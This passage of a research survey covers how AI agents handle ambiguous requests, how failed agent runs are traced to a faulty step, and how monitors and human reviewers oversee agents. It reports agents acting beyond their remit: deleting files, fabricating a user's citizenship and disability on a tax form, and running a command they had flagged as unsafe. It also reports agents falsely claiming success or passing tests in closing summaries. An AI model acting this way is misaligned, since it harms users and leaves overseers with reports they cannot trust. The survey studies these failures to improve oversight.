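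Comparing several programs written by a model doesn't reveal an ambiguous instruction if they all reflect the same guess. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), Richter and Papadakis removed information from a standard set of programming tasks. The model's programs shared a wrong interpretation for 23 to 55% of the altered tasks, depending on the model and the kind of information removed, compared with 10 to 11% of the original tasks.

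*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) is more favourable to the method. It found that ambiguous requirements make a model's outputs less consistent, and that this inconsistency can be a sign of ambiguity. The two findings are compatible, because disagreement between programs is a good reason to ask, but a request may still be ambiguous when they agree. Using different models should help reveal ambiguity. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) reports that programs for ambiguous tasks behaved differently on 28% of inputs when they came from one model and on 57% when they came from two.

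In Mitsui's own method, a model lists the points that a request leaves open, without waiting for a disagreement to appear, and writes two throwaway programs for each point, one for each choice. The system looks for an input on which the two programs give different results and shows both results to a person. The charity's manager might see that a donor who gave $150 in March gets a message under one reading of "last year" and not under the other, which is easier to judge than a question about date ranges. The system then keeps her choice as a test for the final program.

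This produced a suitable input for 92.5% of 40 tasks with a known ambiguity. Mitsui did not test whether people choose well between the results. Asking too many questions could also be a problem. A model that reviewed requests for open points found the known ambiguity in all 30 reviews, but it typically listed seven points, and only 17% of the points concerned that ambiguity.

Ordinary tests can't replace asking for clarification. Of the 600 sets of tests that language models wrote for these tasks, 43% had no test that could distinguish the two readings. In those cases, developers who took passing tests as proof that the program was correct would not learn that it followed only one of the readings.

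### Agents that press on

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent has access to a whole computer. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on a simulated desktop that tests whether agents pursue a goal when they should stop or ask. Thirty are ambiguous or leave out necessary information. In one, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies the current folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. In another, an international student asks for a tax form that keeps the tax low, and the agent invented a citizenship and a disability.

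Across nine models, agents made such unjustified assumptions or decisions in 74% of the ambiguous tasks and carried them through in 43%. Claude Opus 4 made them least often, in 57% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 90%. Two small models carried them through least often, in 17% and 20% of the tasks. Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to limited ability rather than caution. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched people's 94% of the time on a sample of 48.

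Shayegani and colleagues also told the agents to pause before each step and consider whether to continue. Across all 90 tasks, this lowered the average rate of such behaviour from 81% to 61%. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63% to 21%. Some agents recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. One wrote that a command would give everyone access to confidential files, recommended a safer command, and then ran the unsafe one.

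These rates don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents still seldom ask questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on requests from varied users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about something the user had left out and more than half were about something the user had already stated.

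An agent that guesses can also look better than it is when a benchmark scores only the final result. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 20 of one model's 23 successes, the instruction still had at least two possible readings when the agent made its choice, so these were lucky guesses.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made lucky guesses nearly impossible by hiding three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One such fact was how short a "quick pit stop" has to be. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions that targeted one of the hidden facts. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where agents did better than on the programming tasks. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

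| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The third and fourth columns of figures give recall and precision for questions instead of flags. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than half of the gaps, and the best model solved only 9% of the tasks when it had to ask.

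Many of the gaps appear only once the work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description but could not look at the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could. A round of questions about the plan would therefore miss most of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for each relevant question and penalising it for each irrelevant one. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of task it had not been trained on.

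Asking questions helps agents more when it is an explicit part of their task. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and told agents to question a simulated client before starting. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking. Real clients would probably help less, since the simulated client knew every requirement and a second model checked its replies.

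### Too many questions or a silent guess

If an agent's guess has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong guess costs *L*, and a question costs *c*, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption takes up two minutes of the charity manager's time, and the agent's guess about "last year" has a 30% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would send emails to the wrong donors and she would need an hour to fix the mistake, guessing would take up 18 minutes of her time on average, so the agent should ask. If the agent is equally unsure about the colour of a heading, which she can change in ten seconds, it should guess. KnowNo's cut-off ignores *L*, so it treats a choice between two soft drinks the same as a choice between a plastic bowl and a metal one.

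The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. In the task with two scripts, it should read them before it asks anyone. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled when to stop looking. Let *p* now be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

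*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

If *p* and *α* are both 0.5, this chance is 25% at first, 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so asking soon becomes the better choice. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer.

When several agents share one person who answers their questions, each question also delays the answers to the other agents. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that treats each agent separately is always best. In simulations, their method of comparing tasks in pairs had a total cost 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules.

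Timing also affects the value of an answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that the best time to clarify the goal is about 10% of the way through a run. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, and asked its first one 43% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clarifying instructions before the run also made agents succeed more consistently when they repeated a task.

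Some decisions need permission even when no fact is missing. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models ask for it in short scenarios, such as one where an agent cleaning up a folder must decide whether to delete a file permanently. All ten models asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 48% of the time when judging and 4% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but the result is a reason not to rely on the acting agent alone to decide when to ask.

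In another test, three of the models almost perfectly followed written rules about when to ask. The charity's manager could therefore require the agent to ask before sending any email, a rule it can follow without detecting ambiguity. A rule to ask whenever a request is unclear would help less, because the agent would still have to notice that "last year" has two meanings. For minor, reversible choices, the agent can guess and show its assumptions after the run. Microsoft's researchers have tested this approach with people checking a web agent's work.

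## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

Suppose the charity's agent asks which year the manager meant, finishes the job and reports success. A week later, a donor who gave $10 every month complains that nobody thanked her. The manager now knows the run failed, but not which of the ten steps caused the failure. Researchers call the search for that step *failure attribution*.

The best-known test of finding the step where a run went wrong is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs in which several agents shared a research task. For example, one agent browsed the web while another wrote code. A program assembled the teams for 126 runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some have more than 100 steps.

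A judge, usually a language model, reads a failed run and has to name the step that people marked as the decisive mistake. *Exact step accuracy* is the share of runs in which it names that step. A looser measure accepts any answer within one or three steps of it. *Agent accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge names the agent that made the mistake.

Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, marking the step where each failed run went wrong. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers.

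### What makes a step decisive

Failed runs often contain several faults, so the benchmark needs a rule for choosing one. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment. Take a failed run *τ*, replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones to fit. Call the result *τₜ*, and let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. The decisive step is the smallest *t* for which

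*Z*(*τₜ*) = 0.

The charity's run went wrong at step 2, where the agent deleted eleven of the donor's twelve gifts. It left her off the list at step 6 and sent the messages without hers at step 9, but both errors followed from the deletion.

Other researchers choose the step differently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a run as recoverable while a later agent still has the job of catching the mistake. If the charity's system had an agent to check the cleaned file, and that agent let the deletion through, the decisive step would be the check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive step.

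People disagree even when they share a definition. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.64 for agreement on which step went wrong and 0.72 for agreement on which agent was at fault, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even a very good judge would therefore differ from some of the labels.

### Four ways to search a trace

One run from Who&When shows how the methods differ. The agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings:

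- At step 12, the browsing agent retrieves one of the rankings, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
- At step 16, another agent compares the rankings. It leaves out *Demon Slayer* and puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten.
- At step 19, the system reports five shared films. The right answer is six.

The annotators marked step 16. One kind of judge reads the question and the whole trace at once, then names one step in a single answer.

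A judge that works step by step checks each step in order and stops at the first one it thinks contains a mistake. Here it would have to pass 15 steps and then notice that step 16 contradicts a table from four steps earlier. If it had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, it would stop too early in 54% of such runs.

In a binary search, a language model is used to judge whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the trace, and the chosen half is then split the same way. This narrows 20 steps to one in about five questions, but if the first answer is wrong, the search will end at the wrong step.

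All three methods can confuse a mistake with its effects. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page. The agents then try and fail to get back, and these later steps look worse than the click.

The fourth approach deals with this by following dependencies backwards from the failure. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, describe a system called DeFA in which a language model does this in stages:

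1. It records which steps used the results of which earlier steps. In the film run, step 19 used the comparison from step 16, which used the table from step 12.
2. It lists the steps that may have broken a requirement of the task.
3. It traces where each suspicious result came from and what later steps did with it.
4. It asks, for each plausible cause, whether a correct action at that point would have led to the right answer.

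DeFA chose step 16 because the table from step 12 was correct and the count at step 19 only repeated the comparison. For long runs, DeFA reads one segment in full with summaries of the others.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write down how the task should be done before it looks at the steps, so that the agent's faulty reasoning does not influence it. The model then marks suspicious steps and labels the links between them, for instance to show that a later step builds on an earlier one, introduces a new error or corrects an old one. FALAT keeps the three strongest candidates and picks the earliest one that introduced an error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Finally, it compares this step with its neighbours and argues for and against each, in case it settled on its first choice too quickly.

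In both systems the correction is imaginary. The model predicts what would have happened, and nobody runs the task again.

### How often the judges are right

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' best methods identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs and the exact step where the run went wrong in 14.2%. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, were not accurate enough to be useful.

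Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with newer models. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on all 184 runs with GLM-5.2 as the judge.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 |
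| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

DeFA is much better than the other methods at finding the exact step where a run went wrong. Much of this lead comes from following dependencies. When Deng and colleagues hid the links from the final judgement but kept the same candidate steps, exact accuracy fell to 40.2%. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, the simplest method does almost as well as DeFA, and it did slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Someone who reads the surrounding steps anyway would therefore gain little from the more elaborate system. The looser measure also inflates every method's score, because an answer and the three steps on either side can cover seven steps of a ten-step run.

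FALAT's best exact accuracy was 46.0% on the machine-generated runs (with MiniMax 2.5) and 29.1% on the longer hand-built ones (with DeepSeek V3.2). DeFA also did worse on longer runs. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130.

Stronger models need less help to find the failing step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several recent models to identify it. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of the machine-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the hand-built ones. Both figures are higher than FALAT's, but the second appears to be based on only 28 runs, so a single run changes it by 3.6 percentage points.

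Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor with 6,257 failed runs in text form. Its makers inserted the errors, so they know where each one is. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% on the full set in November. It uses a small statistical model, not a language model, to learn from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run.

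The same method found only 27.1% of the faulty steps when it was trained and tested on the natural failures in TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. Two rival methods fell from over 70% to below 20%. Part of the drop comes from TraceElephant's longer runs, which average 27 steps compared with six in Pro, and part may come from having fewer training examples. But a method that mostly counts words can hardly reach 91% on Pro unless the seeded errors are worded differently from the steps around them. Results on Pro are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would find an agent's own mistakes.

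TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs, with a record of what each agent received as well as what it produced. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. In their tests, which used models from 2025 or earlier, a judge that could search the full records found the exact step in 30.3% of runs, compared with 17% when it saw only outputs. Work on DiscoveryAgent, an auditor for research done by AI, has shown that how a trace is organised matters too.

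Letting the judge rerun the task from a suspected step raised the figure from 30.3% to 33.3%. These judges were given the right answer to the task, which the user of an agent normally doesn't have. Without the answer, the figures were 26.1% and 27.6%. In October 2026, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reached 35.7% and 23.2% on two parts of TraceElephant without the answer, using the internal states of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. None of these results come from the strongest current models, which may do better.

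### Whether models hold the answer but fail to state it

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked whether weak judges lack the information needed to find the failing step or have it but fail to report it. As a language model reads a trace, it computes numbers called activations for each step. The researchers used runs with the failing step marked to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that scores each step from its activations. On new runs, the probe picked the step with the highest score.

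Zheng and colleagues tested seven small open models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of three prompting methods found 14.3% of the failing steps in machine-generated runs, while the probe found 47.6%. On hand-built runs, the best prompting method found 7.1% and the probe found 28.6%. They conclude that the models contain the information but do not put it into their answers.

Some parts of the model, called attention heads, pay most attention to the failing step, while others have the most influence on the answer. The researchers took a vote among the first group, then pushed the second group towards the winning step. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on machine-generated runs, but only to 10.7% on hand-built ones.

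The comparison between probing and prompting is not quite fair, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. Training may therefore explain part of the gap, and RecordRoute shows how much training can achieve without a language model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, also found that the activations for the decisive step look much like those for other steps in the run, and had to train a further model to separate them. The activations probably do contain information about which step was decisive, but the signal is weak. For now, a stronger model is the simpler option for a judge, since GPT-5.6 Terra's stated answers were more accurate than any of the small models' probes on both kinds of run.

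### What a reader would save

Suppose a person reads a failed run of 60 steps from the beginning, recognises the decisive mistake on reaching it, and stops there. If the mistake is equally likely to be at any step, they read 30.5 steps on average.

Now a judge flags one step, and the person reads it first. If the flag is wrong, they start from the beginning and read an average of 30 more. When the flag is right with probability *p*, the average is

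*p* + 31(1 − *p*) = 31 − 30*p*.

With DeFA's 17.2% for long runs, this comes to about 26 steps, a saving of 15%.

Reading around the flag works better. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT's answer was within five steps of the right one in 53.4% of the hand-built runs. The person reads these 11 steps first, which takes 6 steps on average if the mistake is among them and 36 if it isn't. The overall average is

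6*p* + 36(1 − *p*) = 36 − 30*p*,

or 20 steps when *p* is 0.534. That saves about a third of the reading, which is useful but far from the promise of reading only the step that matters.

Even this is probably optimistic. The hand-built runs in Zheng and colleagues' test averaged 29 steps, so an 11-step window covered more than a third of a typical run. The same window covers 18% of a 60-step run. If the judge placed it there no better than at random, there would be no saving.

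The calculation also assumes that the person is never misled by the judge. If a judge names step 19 of the film run, the person may confirm that the count there is wrong, correct it, and stop looking, which would leave the faulty comparison in place. None of these papers tested whether people make this mistake, or whether they find the cause faster with a judge's help.

### Runs that did not fail

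Who&When, Pro and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, and the judge is asked to find where each one went wrong. These benchmarks therefore can't measure how often the judge would flag a step in a successful run.

Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 runs fail, and a judge flags one step in every run. If it picks the exact step in 30% of the failed runs, only 6 of its 100 flags mark a decisive mistake, and 80 are in runs that succeeded. A judge that could answer "no mistake" would do better, but these benchmarks do not measure how much better.

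*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) presents a verifier that judges both good and bad work, and is meant to let people review only the parts of a run that probably failed. The system splits a maths problem into small jobs for separate agents. In one example, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs and she eats three. The first subtracting agent answers 5, and the next two agents return nothing. Only the first agent's job needs correcting, although all three failed.

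For each kind of agent, people write criteria for good work, and GPT-4o scores the output against them. A small classifier combines the scores with measures of the agent's confidence and the job's place in the plan, then predicts whether the job passed. The classifier was trained on human labels and was right about 88% of the time on average across four sets of problems.

That figure may overstate accuracy in ordinary use. On the largest set, Sung and colleagues kept only the jobs on which all three labelers agreed, about half the total, which removed the hardest cases. The plans were also short, averaging two to six jobs. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many flags were false alarms. Sung and colleagues left a study with users for later.

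### Why the agent's own summary is a poor guide

People have to know that a run failed before they look for the step that went wrong. The obvious place to check is the agent's closing message, which many developers read instead of the trace.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. A message mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are expected, because a typical session had 59 actions and a summary has to be short. But when a model tried to infer from the message which kinds of action had taken place, it identified only about a fifth of them. Messages were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the code, so an incomplete message is not a useful sign that the code needs correcting.

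The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the work. In some messages, agents also claimed results they had never checked. One agent wrote that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported uploading changes when the log contained no upload. The researchers could not measure how common such claims are, because their automatic check agreed with human labels only 56% of the time.

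In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those. It could declare a task failed, but it never did so in about 9,100 calls to the model. Its earlier commentary sometimes did mention problems. In one failed run, it wrote that it had "been going in circles", then reported that it was done.

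### Alarms during the run

CURA, the system Kumar and colleagues published in August 2026, watches for such signs while the agent works. It doesn't ask a language model for a verdict. At each step it measures six things:

- how often the agent has recently used phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how much text it produces
- whether the step's timing and effects are unusual for that kind of action
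- how far the next screen differs from what a successful run would show
- how the agent moves among screens it has already visited
- how much new material appears on the screen

CURA converts each measure to a common scale and adds them up to get a score *Sₜ* for step *t*, where a higher score means more risk. One odd step proves little, so the system accumulates the evidence with a method from 1950s industrial inspection known as CUSUM:

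*Wₜ* = max(0, *Wₜ*₋₁ + *Sₜ* − 0.5).

The total starts at zero. Each step adds its score minus 0.5, but the total never drops below zero. If three steps score 2.5, 2.5 and −4, the total goes to 2, then 4, then back to 0. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in the main experiment. A run bad enough to score 2.5 at every step would add 2 each time and trigger the alarm at the ninth step.

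To set the threshold, the designers choose a limit on false alarms, such as 10% of successful runs. They calibrate the threshold on successful runs that they did not use to build the scores, starting with a very high value. A statistical test checks whether the alarms in these runs are few enough to rule out a true rate above 10%. If so, they lower the threshold and test again, and they keep the last one that passes. The true rate of false alarms is then within the limit with 95% probability over the choice of calibration runs. Passing with a 10% limit takes at least 29 successful runs, because if the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no alarms in 29 runs would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

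CURA uses past cases much as KnowNo does, but it limits false alarms, whereas KnowNo limits how often the right option is missing. CURA does not guarantee how many failures it will detect. Its limit on false alarms also stops holding when the runs change. The false-alarm rate tripled after the researchers gave the agent a stronger planner.

The table shows the results for three limits. The share of alarms that were real follows from the 71 failures and 290 successes.

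| False-alarm limit | Failures detected | Successful runs with an alarm | Alarms that were real | Median steps before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.2% | 2.4% | 20 of 27 | 42 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 6.6% | 30 of 49 | 31 |
| 20% | 60.6% | 15.9% | 43 of 89 | 19 |

At the 10% limit, a person who answered the alarms would look at 49 runs instead of 361 and see 30 of the 71 failures, typically with 31 steps left. About 60% of the alarms were real, but that share depends on how often runs fail. If only 5% of runs failed, it would be about 25%.

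Much of CURA's success comes from failing runs lasting longer. An alarm based only on how much text the agent had produced detected 34% of failures, while CURA detected 41% on held-out runs at a similar false-alarm rate. With 71 failures, the difference is about five runs.

The monitor is weakest when an agent fails quickly and without visible trouble. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, but 22% in web browsing and none in document editing. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the style the user wanted. The monitor would probably also miss the charity agent's mistake, because deleting rows that look like duplicates takes one smooth step.

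An alarm also doesn't show what went wrong, so whoever responds still has to find the faulty step. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict the type of failure from the same signals and did little better than chance.

The overseer in their experiment was Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, not a person. When an alarm sounded, it read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then sent the agent a short correction or made it plan again. The agent retried 70 of the failed tasks with the 20% limit. Opus 5 was called in on 38, and the agent completed 23. When Opus 5 did the planning for all 70, the agent also completed 23. Some of these successes were probably luck, since an agent that fails a task once may succeed the next time without help.

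False alarms also did harm. When the researchers reran the 46 successful tasks that had set off an alarm, this time with Opus 5 able to intervene, the agent completed only 38 of them. Even so, the overall share of tasks completed rose from 80.3% to 84.5%. The study did not test whether a person would be better at recognising a false alarm and leaving the agent alone, or would interfere just as often.

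## Google DeepMind's experiment: sending doubtful facts to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured whether people catch more errors when a verifier sends them the doubtful items. None of the studies of failed runs measured this. An AI verifier and paid reviewers judged whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, and the researchers varied what the reviewers saw.

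A sentence is simpler to check than an agent's step because a reviewer can judge it on its own with a web search. To judge step 6 of the charity's task, the reviewer has to know what happened at step 2. The routing problem is the same, though, because the verifier is right more often than the people, nobody has time to check everything, and designers must decide which items to send and what to show with them. Many entries in a trace are themselves factual claims, such as "these rows are duplicates" or "all tests passed".

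DeepMind's interest goes beyond fact-checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. The plan includes "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone.

### How the verifier works

The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with the chatbot, then called Bard, in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

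The verifier was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five stages:

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims. "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" contains two: that strawberries contain the vitamin, and that the amount is a large share of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
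3. It selects the most relevant quotations, such as one giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It rates the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the verifier 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the answer, and its share of the valid outputs was the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts are "accurate" and 13 are "inaccurate", the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

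Like comparing repeated programs, this method misses mistakes that all the runs share, such as relying on the same misleading web page. The scores were still fairly well calibrated.

### Sending 280 sentences to people

The reviewers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. In the first round, about five people judged each of the 1,918 sentences without help. Individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, while the verifier was right 87.7% of the time.

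Reviewers were more accurate than the verifier when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the verifier was right 60.5% of the time, while the reviewers' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the reviewers' answers for these sentences and the verifier's for the rest. The counts in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

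| Sentences | Number | Verifier alone is right | Right after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,513 (92.4%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The 92.4% comes from subtracting 169 from the 1,682 right answers, which leaves 1,513 right answers among the other 1,638 sentences. Routing corrected a net of about 30 sentences and took roughly 1,500 individual judgements.

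The experiment flags the verifier's low-confidence verdicts for human review. The verifier made 236 errors, and 111 of them were among the 280 flagged sentences, so the flag had a recall of 47% and a precision of 40%. Reviewers would not see the other 125 errors, so even perfect review of the 280 sentences could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. But the exact number matters little, because a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also did better than the verifier alone.

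### What to show the reviewers

The researchers then tested whether the verifier's work could help people with the doubtful sentences. They compared ten conditions, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the verifier's output:

- **Search results:** the searches and the pages they found.
- **Evidence:** the quotations that the verifier had selected, with links.
- **Reasoning:** the separate claims and an explanation for each.
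- **Verdicts:** the ratings of the claims or of the whole sentence.
- **Confidence:** a label and a number, such as "low (65%)".

One group saw only search results, and another saw search results and evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The ninth group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was not.

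Only search results with evidence raised accuracy significantly. The table shows how often individual reviewers were right on the 280 sentences, split by whether the verifier was right.

| What reviewers saw | Verifier right | Verifier wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

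The paper does not state the 45% figure, but it can be calculated from the others. Seeing the verifier's reasoning and verdicts helped people a great deal when the verifier was right but misled them when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit.

People still relied too much on the verifier when they saw its confidence score, whether the score came with the full output or with only the verdict. Among people who saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, accuracy fell when the verifier was wrong, but not by enough to rule out chance. All nine groups had read warnings that the information could be misleading.

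Evidence probably worked better because people were sent the doubtful sentences. The verifier is wrong on two in five of these, so its verdict is a poor guide, but the pages it found may still be useful. A quotation about the daily need for vitamin C is worth reading whatever the verifier's verdict, and the reviewer still has to reach a conclusion. For the same reason, the charity's manager should see the twelve gifts with their dates before any verdict on whether they are duplicates.

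Search results alone made almost no difference, with 68.7% of answers right. The debate group scored 64.9%, slightly below people without help, though the difference was not significant. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but reviewers may have ignored the debate text, which was twice as long as the text in the next longest version. The verifier had also not been trained to argue both sides.

Every version of the help made reviewers slower, and showing evidence slowed them more than most other versions did. The researchers offered some reviewers double pay if at least 80% of their answers were right, but this did not prevent over-reliance. Those who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided reviewers when the verifier was wrong.

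### How practice changed the results

The study's highest total, 91.3%, came from showing people the search results and evidence for the doubtful sentences and taking a majority vote. This implies that the majorities were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences.

The evidence does not explain all of the improvement, because some of the reviewers were practised. The researchers had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before, to collect enough judgements per sentence. Practice made a difference in a later round, where single reviewers without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the doubtful ones, up from 67.3%.

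Showing these better reviewers the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Routing with majority votes gave a total accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Showing the full output, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered single reviewers' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A display that helps newcomers can therefore become useless or harmful as they improve, so a company that tests one on new staff should test it again a few months later. The verifier will also change. This one used a 2024 model, and people may have less to add to one that uses a current model.

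### When a review is worth its cost

The DeepMind study counted every error as equally bad and every review as free. In practice, a designer should send an item to a person when

*prL* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *r* the chance that the person corrects it if so, *L* the harm from an uncorrected error, and *c* the cost of the review. The simpler rule for when a robot should ask, *pL* > *c*, assumes that the person is always right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) makes the same assumption and expresses the rule as a confidence level: the agent should act alone only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*/*L*.

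Suppose a review takes the charity's manager two minutes and she corrects 70% of the errors she looks at. How doubtful a step must be to be worth reviewing then depends on the stakes.

| Time an uncorrected error would cost | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | never |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 1 hour | 4.8% |
| 8 hours | 0.6% |

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if she has time for only a fixed number of reviews, she should choose the items with the largest expected saving, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a review can still do anything about the error. For example, reviewing an email that has already gone out would be a poor use of her two minutes.

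For agents, *L* is hard to estimate because later steps build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the basic harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review. Reviewing would never be worthwhile if errors stayed isolated, but because they spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

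The rule also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. In the DeepMind study, unaided people gave the wrong answer on 28.7% of the doubtful sentences that the verifier had judged correctly. If *s* is the chance that a reviewer spoils a right item, and spoiling it does as much harm as leaving an error in place, the condition becomes

*prL* − (1 − *p*)*sL* > *c*.

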